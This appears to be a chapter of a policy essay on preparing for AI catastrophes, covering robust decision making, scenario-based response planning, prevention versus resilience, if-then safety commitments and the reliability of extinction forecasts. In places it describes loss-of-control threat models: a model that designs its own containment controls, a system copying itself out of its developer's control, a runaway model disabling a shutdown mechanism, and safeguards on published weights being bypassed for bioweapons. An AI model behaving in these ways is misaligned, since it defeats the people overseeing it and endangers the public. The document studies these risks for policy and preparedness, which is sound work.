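The best-developed form of monitor-and-adapt comes from RAND. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed that planners facing deep uncertainty should look for a robust plan rather than the best plan for the most likely future. A robust plan performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values.

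They measure this by "regret", the difference between how well a plan does in a given future and how well the best available plan would have done there. The table shows an invented example of a town choosing a sea wall, with total costs, including flood damage, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Sea rises a little | Sea rises a lot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| High wall | 5 | 5 | 4 |
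| Low wall on foundations that can carry a higher one | 2 | 6 | 1 |

If the sea rises a lot, the low wall costs $10 million where the high wall would have cost $5 million, so its regret is $5 million. The wall with strong foundations is never the cheapest choice, but its regret is never more than $1 million. The town can see this without knowing how likely a large rise is. But if engineers knew that a large rise had only a 1 per cent chance, the plain low wall would be the better buy, with an expected cost of $1.09 million against $2.04 million for the wall with strong foundations.

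Real problems have far too many futures for a table, so the method relies on a computer:

1. The parties list the actions open to them, the uncertainties outside their control, their measures of success and the relationships that connect all these.
2. The computer generates hundreds to millions of futures, as varied as possible. Analysts should include doubtful ones, because leaving out a future that matters does more harm than including an impossible one.
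3. It calculates each plan's regret in each future, by each party's measure of success.
4. It searches for futures in which the most promising plan fails.
5. People revise the plan to deal with those failures, often by adding a rule for changing course, and the search begins again.
6. When time or ideas run out, decision-makers look at the failures that remain and judge whether to accept them.

The RAND team demonstrated the method on the conflict between economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. All 16 policies that fixed the effort against pollution in advance failed badly in a wide range of futures. A policy of holding emissions intensity constant did better, but it could ruin poorer countries if cleaner production there cost about ten times as much as in the past. The team then added a safety valve that relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1 per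 cent of GDP. With this change, the policy had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. The best alternative would have been a better choice only if decision-makers thought each of those 51 nearly ten times as likely as any other future. The team used probabilities only for this final comparison. The model was deliberately simple, and the team made no policy recommendations from it.

### Signposts

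Robust plans usually contain signposts, observations chosen in advance as warnings that the plan needs to change. The idea comes from Assumption-Based Planning, a method the US Army has used. The method combines signposts with shaping actions, intended to influence which future comes about, and hedging actions, intended to limit the damage if that future is bad.

A water agency in Southern California shows how much signposts can add. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency wrote a 25-year plan that took no account of climate change. RAND later tested it in 200 cases with different assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's own performance. In about 120 of them the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate. The plan was mainly vulnerable to a combination of less rain, less water soaking into the ground, and larger climate effects on imported water than anyone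 had expected. The number of costly cases fell to about 30 when the agency kept the same first steps but compared supply with demand every five years and took corrective action if the gap passed a set threshold. The agency adopted this approach and added more recycling and storage, which brought the number down to 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, the plan won support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change.

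The same RAND publication describes how the method reversed an official conclusion. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that the guarantee saved money over a very wide range of assumptions, including almost any level of compensation above zero. The analysts took one input, the likelihood of attacks, from a commercial firm's estimate and then varied it. Robust decision making can therefore use probabilities where they exist, as long as the conclusion does not depend on one of them being right.

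Both successes relied on computer models of well-understood systems, and nobody has a comparable model of an AI catastrophe to run thousands of times. The 2003 study warns of another difficulty, that simply minimising the largest regret can give unreasonable results because one very unlikely disaster may determine which plan is chosen. If the list of AI futures includes human extinction, almost any affordable measure that might prevent it will look worthwhile, and somebody has to judge whether that future belongs on the list. The RAND team tried to avoid this problem by looking at how plans perform across many futures and showing decision-makers where a plan fails. The team acknowledged that whoever chooses a plan implicitly treats the futures in which that plan fails as unimportant.

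### What people learn by acting out a disaster

People who prepare without probabilities can still draw on other kinds of knowledge. Collier uses "enactment" for a way of learning about a society by acting out a catastrophe that has not happened, and holds that it differs fundamentally from the familiar kind of social knowledge. *The myth of preparedness* draws a similar contrast between an archive of past events and what people learn from continual rehearsal.

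Limn's *Issue Number One* recounts that American planners in the thermonuclear age worried about gaps in what they would need to know to run the economy after an attack. William Stead, a consultant, testified that officials would probably be working with "a severely damaged economy" and had to learn how to manage it. Production statistics showed how much steel the country made in a normal year, but not which undamaged steelworks would stand idle because its only supplier of some part had burned down. A planner could find that out by marking imaginary bomb damage on a map and following the consequences from factory to factory.

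A database of past AI incidents has the same limitation. It may show how often chatbots have given dangerous advice, but not whether a ministry's duty official could get a cloud company to act on a Sunday night, which a rehearsal could reveal.

The experts who developed enactment also wanted to estimate the likelihood and consequences of disasters, however, so Collier does not treat it as opposed to calculation. Acting out a disaster can supply the damage figures for a risk model. But participants discover only what the script allows. British planners who rehearsed for influenza with a script in which everyone infectious had symptoms would not have learned how to handle infectious people without them.

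### Three AI emergencies

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, published in July 2024, was an early application of this approach to AI. It proposes five steps: identify a threat, describe a plausible scenario, list the ways the US government could detect it, list the ways the government could prevent or respond to it, and look for gaps. The paper does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. It starts from assumptions that many AI researchers consider plausible, such as that AI could greatly speed up AI research and that developers might be unable to control their systems' goals. It argues that the associated risks are worth preparing for if even some of these assumptions are true.

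In one scenario, a company uses its newest model to automate its own research. The previous model made research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it ten times faster. Safety staff ask for a pause, but managers refuse because a less careful rival might overtake them. Soon few people understand the experiments, and the model has designed most of the controls meant to contain it. Employees would probably notice the danger first, so the government might learn of it from whistleblowers or regular interviews with researchers. It might also detect the danger through its own tests of the model. Within 48 hours, it should halt development, secure the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) and bring together AI and security experts. The main gap is in escalation, because a junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not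 see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security.

In another scenario, a developer pauses work on a similar model because its safeguards are not ready, and a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. Intelligence agencies might detect the plan beforehand by monitoring foreign communications. After the theft, the government has few options, so the study focuses on prevention rather than response and recommends much tighter security. The gap in preparedness here is the lack of a close working relationship between AI companies and the intelligence agencies.

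In the third scenario, a company publishes the weights of a powerful model after tests suggest its safeguards will hold. Within a few months, somebody finds an inexpensive way around them, and people use the model to help make biological weapons. Employees who had doubted the safeguards could have warned the government beforehand, but the rules at the time did not require companies to report dangerous capabilities they noticed outside formal safety tests. Nobody can take back published weights, so the study again recommends prevention, this time through government oversight of such releases.

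The exercise identified specific gaps without using probabilities, as its method is meant to. But in two of the three cases, it led to the conclusion that a response would come too late. Its standard of plausibility also does not help a government choose among threats. A government could think of hundreds of plausible emergencies, and it cannot prepare a separate plan for each.

### Scenarios on three axes

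In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues, working in a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, set out to make that choice systematic. They adapted capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security that starts from what responders must be able to do.

The team's first concern was to avoid a bias like that of the US National Planning Scenarios, where 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism and this skewed the resulting list of response capabilities. The team therefore took four kinds of threat (loss of control, concentration of power, biological misuse and cyberattack) and chose three yes-or-no questions, or axes, for each. For cyberattacks, the axes are whether somebody intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts on its own or a human approves each important action. These give eight combinations. One would include a crime wave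 in which thousands of people direct AI tools against small firms, and another would include an accident in which a single company's autonomous system disables a network.

The team looked for a scenario for every combination, prioritizing variety over likelihood. When several scenarios fitted, it chose the most severe. The axes differ between threats, and for loss of control they are whether the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself.

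Each response capability consists of an action and a target. "Contain" combined with "deployment" means cutting off access to a model already in use, and "contain" combined with "compute" means cutting off the computing power it runs on. The team listed 65 such pairs. Raters judge every pair in every scenario, writing down their reasons before their scores. They first answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

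- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this response capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation? A "no" means that the government must build it in advance.
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because no realistic substitute exists?

They then give each action two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness is negligible, partial or major (the action changes the course of the crisis). Externalities, or side effects, are low (money and staff time only), significant or severe (for example, harm that lasts for years after the action ends). Scoring the two separately prevents a drastic measure's effectiveness from hiding its side effects.

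A government can then apply whichever rule suits its aims, and count the scenarios in which each response capability passes:

- No-regret: it is applicable, at least partly effective, and has no severe side effects.
- Decisive-only: it has a major effect and no severe side effects.
- Do-no-harm: it is at least partly effective and has only low side effects.
- Load-bearing: it is necessary and at least partly effective.
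- Worst-case insurance: it passes the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence. (One formula in the paper also counts global catastrophes short of that.)

"No-regret" is used more loosely here than "regret" is in robust decision making, because nobody compares the response capability with the best alternative and the ratings leave out the cost of building it. A government might still regret such a measure if it spent its whole budget on it.

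### A small example

This example uses four invented scenarios: criminals use AI to attack hospitals, fake messages from banks start a run on deposits, malfunctioning AI agents flood the payment system, and a runaway model spreads through data centres around the world. Only the last threatens human existence. The government is considering a standing crisis team, an agreement with data centres to cut off computing power on request, and the power to shut down the country's internet. In the table, E is effectiveness, X is side effects, and a dash means the measure does not apply.

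| Response capability | Hospital attack | Bank run | Payment failure | Runaway model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis team | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 |
| Data-centre cut-off | – | – | – | E3, X2, necessary |
| Internet shutdown | E3, X3 | E3, X3 | E3, X3 | – |

The crisis team passes the no-regret rule in four scenarios, the data-centre cut-off in one and the internet shutdown in none. Under worst-case insurance, only the cut-off passes, in one scenario. The crisis team falls from first place to joint last because, although it helps with the runaway model, the response could succeed without it. The cut-off's significant side effects do not count against it because the insurance rule sets no limit on side effects.

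The internet shutdown fails under both rules, although it has a major effect in three scenarios. If the government had added up the effectiveness scores, the shutdown would have come first with nine points, ahead of the crisis team with eight and the cut-off with three. Mengesha and colleagues use pass-or-fail conditions instead of a total partly so that a high score on one scale cannot make up for an unacceptable one on another.

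### Are unweighted scenarios neutral?

Counting every scenario equally implicitly judges their likelihood, because it gives each of the four scenarios in the example a weight of one quarter. If somebody replaced the runaway model with four variants of it, there would be seven scenarios, and the data-centre cut-off would pass the no-regret rule in four of them, or 57 per cent, up from 25 per cent. A back-up system for bank and hospital records that helped in two of the other three scenarios would fall from 50 per cent to 29 per cent, so the two measures would swap ranks although nobody had learned anything about the world.

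Mengesha and colleagues accept this objection. They describe counting without weights as "a stance and not neutrality", because the mix of scenarios in the library then determines how much each kind of future counts. They reply that explicit weights would bring back the prediction problem the method is meant to avoid, and that fixed axes at least make the bias visible. This is a reasonable defence of the more modest claim that the method moves the judgement about which futures matter into the choice of scenarios, where critics can see it and propose a different set. Critics could question, for example, the practice of taking the most severe scenario for each combination, which already tilts the library towards extreme events.

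A further test, from robust decision making, is to try many different weights and see whether the ranking changes. In the original example, no set of weights could rank another measure above the crisis team under the no-regret rule, because the team passes in every scenario. People who disagree about how likely each scenario is could therefore still agree to set up the team. They would need to settle their disagreement only to choose between measures that help in different scenarios, such as the cut-off and the back-up records.

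### The pilot

The researchers did the ratings themselves and had time to rate only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. The paper calls the results illustrative. Rating all 65 against 28 scenarios would mean filling 1,820 cells with up to five judgements each, and more than one expert should rate each cell.

Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and joint international action, ranked at or near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this held up in a full study, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules overlap. Every response capability that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule in a scenario also passes the no-regret rule. The rules that differed most also gave the most different results. Coordination seems to help in most emergencies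 but to resolve very few of them. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model passed in 32 per cent.

Scenarios that threatened human existence required only four response capabilities that global catastrophes did not. All four were forms of containment, aimed at computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. A government that wanted to prepare for these extreme cases would at least have a short list to start from.

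Most of the 13 would need advance preparation. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a competent government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological misuse (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where existing institutions could do more. These ratings assume a generally capable government, so a real one might do worse. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revise the scenarios at agreed signposts, but they leave others to decide when a government should start investing in what it lacks.

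The most troubling result comes from a loss-of-control scenario in which 12 of the 13 response capabilities the team rated were necessary. The number could be higher, because the team did not rate the other 52. The definition of "necessary" is broad, since it includes anything that another necessary capability depends on, and other raters might find more substitutes. But if the finding is even roughly right, the parts of a response cannot make up for one another. If each of 12 parts works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, all 12 work together only 28 per cent of the time. Raising that to 89 per cent would require each part to work 99 per cent of the time. A government that had built six of the 12 could coordinate, monitor and issue warnings, but still be unable to stop the system.

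## The case for putting prevention first

If a government needs a dozen things to go right before it can stop a runaway AI system, it may do better to make sure that nobody builds one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out this position at length. Both belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

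1. AI companies are trying to build systems that far outperform people at every kind of intellectual work, and they may succeed in the 2020s or 2030s.
2. Nobody knows how to inspect the goals of such a system or shape them reliably, and learning how may take decades.
3. Competition will push companies to let the systems act with little supervision anyway.
4. A system with the wrong goals would probably take control from people, and human extinction would be the likely result.
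5. Defensive technology will not always be enough to prevent the harm, and nobody can recover from extinction.
6. Governments should therefore halt the most advanced AI work before it reaches that point, for decades if necessary.

The argument depends most on the fourth claim, and Barnett and Scher refer readers to other works for the reasons to believe it. They accept that governments lack the political will for a halt today. For now, they ask for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide if governments decide to. They expect people who doubt the danger to support it too, because the same powers would help against terrorists.

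An off switch resembles preparedness in that governments would build it in advance, without agreeing on the odds of a catastrophe. Emergency response is only the first stage of the plan, however. It would deal with an immediate threat, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. A pause of months or years would follow, and then a moratorium long enough for researchers to learn how to build such systems safely. Barnett and Scher consider emergency measures insufficient without the later stages.

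They concede that a halt would be hard to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and could help an authoritarian government if the wrong people controlled it. Even this plan requires some forecasting, because governments would have to judge when to use the switch, and a false alarm would be expensive and a late decision useless.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, goes further. Asked in a survey how societies could become more resilient to AI, he replied in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that other efforts at resilience are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct", and called for an international ban on developing more powerful systems. The quoted claim is true, but it does not show that those efforts are meaningless now. Krueger thinks extinction could be more likely than not but is not certain, so people may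 survive and need working hospitals and power grids. Work on resilience is a mistake only if it takes money or attention from something that would do more to prevent extinction.

### Only one try

In November 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars new software to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so they lost contact and could not send a correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues from this case that a way of correcting mistakes does not give a one-chance project more chances, because the correction can fail too. The equivalent for AI would be a shutdown system that a runaway model disables before anyone can use it.

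Yudkowsky's second example, NASA's loss of the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, concerns the limits of testing. The best explanation is that fuel vapours had leaked and collected in the probe's pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth could have reproduced exactly. Yudkowsky argues that tests of AI have a similar weakness, because researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to defeat humanity. If such a system reasons correctly, it will conclude that it cannot win, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what a stronger one would do.

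Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with people learning from earlier systems, and with a superintelligent system taking time to win. France had learned a great deal from the First World War when it built the Maginot Line, and the German army took days to cross the Ardennes in 1940. But the French discovered what was wrong with their plan too late to act on it.

Critics question whether AI has to involve a single decisive test. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) ties the idea to the first moment, if there is one, when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. According to a reader's comment under Yudkowsky's post, several critics think researchers could prepare before then by studying dangerous goals in weak systems, if the goals appear that early, or by using weak systems to do much of the safety work, if the goals appear only in strong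 ones. The commenter acknowledges that lessons from weak systems might not carry over to strong ones. Some lessons do carry over, but the main disagreement is about whether enough of them would, and an analogy with a space probe cannot settle that.

### Separating catastrophe from recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, provide a simple formula that makes the argument from irreversibility easier to examine. They consider three permanent losses: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people can never rebuild, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The probability that at least one of them happens is

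*p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*

where *p* is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three losses if that catastrophe happens, and *r* is the probability of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe. People might, for example, gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, and Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers in it. The table uses invented numbers, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of permanent loss if no catastrophe occurs. It compares a world in which people would usually recover from a catastrophe with one in which they never could.

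| Measure | Risk of permanent loss if *Q* starts at 80% | Risk of permanent loss if *Q* starts at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3% | 11% |
| Halve the chance of catastrophe | 2% | 6% |
| Raise *Q* by ten percentage points | 2% | 10% |

In the first world the two measures reduce the risk of permanent loss equally, although halving the chance of catastrophe also prevents half of the catastrophes people would have survived. In the second, prevention is five times as effective. People who put prevention first are usually thinking of something like the second world, and emergency planners of something like the first. Both may be right about different events, since people could recover from an attack on a power grid but not from extinction. Neither measure affects the 1 per cent risk of gradual loss, which may never produce an emergency that a response team could handle.

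Sienicki and Sienicki also warn about judging a policy by the recovery rate. Suppose that, of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, eight points are recoverable and two are not. A new rule reduces the recoverable portion to two points and the unrecoverable portion to one and a half. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe falls from 80 to 57 per cent, even though people are safer because both kinds of catastrophe are less likely.

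They also caution against treating prevention and recovery as separate. The same monitoring team might notice a danger early and later guide the repairs, and a backup plan may depend on the network it is supposed to replace.

### If-then commitments as a middle way

Few developers or governments want either to halt AI development because of a forecast or to wait for a disaster. If-then commitments offer a compromise based on tests instead of forecasts. Development continues until a model proves dangerous, and then the developer must add safeguards or stop. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents them as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

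Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus unless strong filters and tight security are in place. The threshold is that ability, which nobody can test directly without making the virus, so the developer uses a substitute, such as ten harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. If the developer considers the threshold crossed when novices using the model complete seven tasks, it might set an alarm at five to leave time to build the safeguards. It then tries to break the finished safeguards and assesses the remaining risk.

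The results of such tests are often unclear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. A developer in this position may release a dangerous model if it waits for proof, or hold back a safe one if it acts on doubt.

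Errors in the test and the safeguard also add up. If the test catches nine in ten dangerous models, and the safeguard stops nine in ten misuse attempts on the models the test catches, about 19 per cent of all attempts still get through. That failure rate might be tolerable for fraud, but not for a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

### Anthropic revises its promise

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund (2026) explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, and committed the company to pause if its safeguards could not keep up. Under the policy, Anthropic implemented the stronger safeguards for one level, and it credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own.

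In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) quotes one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. The new policy relies more on published risk reports, external review and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) says the changes are meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

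*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post defending the revision, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. So the original promise also depended on what other companies did, which was easy to overlook. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has largely given up firm barriers to releasing models and will instead rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. The criticism is partly fair, since a commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep. But a company that paused alone might only hand the lead to a less careful rival, and then the pause would not prevent much.

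In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Neither a fixed trigger nor an incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the probability of an AI disaster is not fixed and that developers and governments can change it by how they act. The delay fits that view, but it also shows how much prevention now depends on the judgement of each company's leaders.

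### Thresholds that do not match

Even firm commitments would be hard to compare. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues examined three leading companies' written policies on cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Anthropic had no threshold. An earlier policy had deferred setting one, and the February revision removed the category. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the outcome, and applies when a model helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's two thresholds depend on what the model can do. The lower one applies, for example, to a model that can carry out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

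The same model could therefore require stronger safeguards at OpenAI but not at Google DeepMind. Companies also rely heavily on their own private tests, which outsiders can't easily check. Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, because a company with strict thresholds loses business to one whose weaker thresholds sound much the same. They propose a common minimum that any company could exceed and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached it.

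For cyberattacks, the proposed measure is the expected harm that a model adds in a year, adjusted for how the developer releases it. Suppose the limit is $1 billion, and a model would add $800 million if anyone could use it through the developer's servers. Restricting access to vetted customers might cut the harm to a quarter of that, or $200 million. Publishing the weights might double the $800 million to $1.6 billion, because users could remove the safeguards. The developer could offer the model through its servers but not publish the weights.

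But this brings back the estimates that if-then commitments were supposed to avoid. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised losses by 1 per cent would therefore add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. They describe their other inputs as illustrative assumptions, and they found too little evidence to propose a limit for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they suggest watching instead for a model that breaks the established trend in the rate of progress.

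### Does planning to cope displace prevention?

People who put prevention first also object to preparedness because planning for a disaster can make it seem inevitable or even acceptable. Emergency planners often say that a disaster is a matter of "when", not "if". That is reasonable for hurricanes, which nobody can prevent. But a catastrophic AI system would exist only because people had decided to build it, and a government that discusses only its response has already accepted that decision.

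Lakoff's SSRC essay on Hurricane Katrina describes how this narrowing happens. After a week in the flooded city, the television correspondent Anderson Cooper concluded that "we are not as ready as we can be". Lakoff thought most people would draw this lesson, because hardly anyone opposes being prepared. It would lead to better flood defences, evacuation plans and communications, but not to questions about why so many residents were poor, why elderly people lived in isolation or why officials had planned so badly for the Gulf Coast's environment. Emergency planners measure how many extra patients a hospital can take, but they don't treat the share of residents without health insurance as a measure of readiness.

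The same could happen with AI. Officials might rehearse how to restore a hospital's computers after an attack without asking whether the hospital should depend on one AI supplier, or who would be hurt most if it failed. Still, Lakoff predicted where attention would go but did not measure whether disaster planning had reduced support for fighting poverty. Emergency planning could also help prevention. Barnett and Scher hope that a small AI emergency, if people survive it, might serve as a warning and persuade governments to halt development. They therefore rank emergency planning among the most important topics for research.

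### Prevention becomes harder as AI spreads

The main argument for preparing anyway is that restrictions on AI models become less effective over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made this argument early. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company was offering the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government can supervise a few large developers, but supervising thousands of small ones would be impractical and intrusive.

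Safeguards fail in other ways too. Some developers publish models without them, small teams can cheaply remove them from published models, and thieves or careless researchers can leak a model its developer meant to protect. Effective safeguards may also block useful work, as when a filter against bioterrorism stops a student from learning about viruses.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want societies to adapt, by reducing the harm that a given capability does once people have it. They divide the measures into three kinds, which they illustrate with an attack on critical infrastructure:

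- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier, for example through international agreements to prosecute the attackers.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to strengthen computer security.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example with spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

Of the three kinds of adaptation, avoidance and defence prevent harm without restricting the AI model, and only remedy takes place after the harm has begun. Much of what people call resilience is therefore a form of prevention. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep adapting in these ways. They recommend it as a complement to restrictions on AI, much as countries build flood defences while cutting emissions.

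Barnett and Scher accept that capabilities will spread but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that governments should prepare to impose a halt soon because it will become harder as more people can build advanced AI. They doubt that defences can keep up, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. The balance probably differs between dangers. A software company can send a security fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute. Bernardi and colleagues' approach offers much less against a sudden AI takeover than against their own example of loss of control, in which people gradually come to rely too much on AI decision-makers.

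Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan renewed the case for adaptation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), calling societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If so, societies would have time to adapt. But slow adoption would give little protection if a few advanced systems could cause a catastrophe before most organisations had adopted them. Even if resilience is neglected, it may not work against every danger.

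### Which disagreements are about facts?

Much of this dispute is about facts, even when people argue about it in moral terms. The factual questions include whether lessons from weak AI systems apply to strong ones, how fast dangerous capabilities spread, whether rivals would follow a company that paused, and whether emergency planning weakens support for prevention. Evidence could change people's minds about these questions, although some of it may arrive too late. Krueger's claim that the risk remaining without a ban is unacceptable depends on both a factual estimate of that risk and a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

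Suppose a halt would remove a 1 per cent chance of extinction but delay medical advances that would have saved 50 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, so even somebody who cares only about people alive today should favour the halt. If the chance is half a per cent, the expected deaths fall to 40 million, and the same person should oppose it. Somebody who also gives substantial weight to future generations would favour the halt in both cases, since extinction would prevent billions more people from ever living. The difference between the two risk estimates therefore changes the decision only for the first person.

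The halt also involves a choice about political power. Barnett and Scher rate a halt as having a low risk of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war, but a medium risk of locking in bad values or an oppressive government. Someone could agree with all four ratings and still reject the halt because they would rather accept a greater risk of disaster than give any authority the power to stop AI development everywhere.

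## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be known well enough to act on?

Somebody who would support a halt to AI development at a 1 per cent risk of extinction, but oppose it at half a per cent, needs an estimate that is right to within a factor of two. Published estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not base policy on any of them. (Both later joined Bommasani in making the case for societal resilience.)

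Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: count similar events in the past, deduce the probability from a trusted model, or offer a personal judgement, perhaps backed by a record of accurate predictions. They argue that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI. They do not object to such forecasts as research or as a guide for private companies. But a government that restricts what people may do with AI has to justify the restriction to those who lose by it, and a probability that nobody can explain does not help it do that.

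### Counting past events and deducing from a model

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might shift by 20 per cent depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar, but it would still be accurate enough to set a premium. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

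The objection is convincing for extinction but weaker for smaller disasters, because less severe harms have more precedents. SaferAI, for instance, could count past ransomware attacks.

Scientists can sometimes deduce the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has observed, such as an asteroid impact that destroys civilisation. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, because the same physics governs both. With data from nuclear tests, they can also work out how large an impact would darken the skies for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, no known law connects a chatbot's bad advice to a system that takes over data centres. Some researchers have tried to deduce how much computing power human-level AI would need from the number of calculations a human brain performs, but their estimates rest on much weaker assumptions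 and do not address loss of control.

A fault tree does not solve this problem. Nobody has counted the small failures that might add up to a runaway AI system, so experts would have to guess most of the inputs.

### The 2022 tournament

That leaves personal judgement. The most elaborate attempt to collect it was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons and others "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The participants explained their estimates to each other and could earn money by changing other people's minds. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were as follows:

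| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The upper figure for the experts is at least a hundred times the lower figure for the superforecasters. Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were methodically weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they were trying to confirm what they already thought, with little fear of embarrassment because nobody would check the answers for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was, which supports this explanation.

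Who took part and how the questions were asked may also have affected the estimates. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI extinction is common. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, than when asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested how much less.

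### Can a track record show whom to believe?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past accuracy cannot show whether their estimates of rare dangers are reliable, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate such dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. This forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but this would rarely matter on a normal mix of questions. Under one standard scoring rule, the more accurate forecaster would have to make about 100 million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score.

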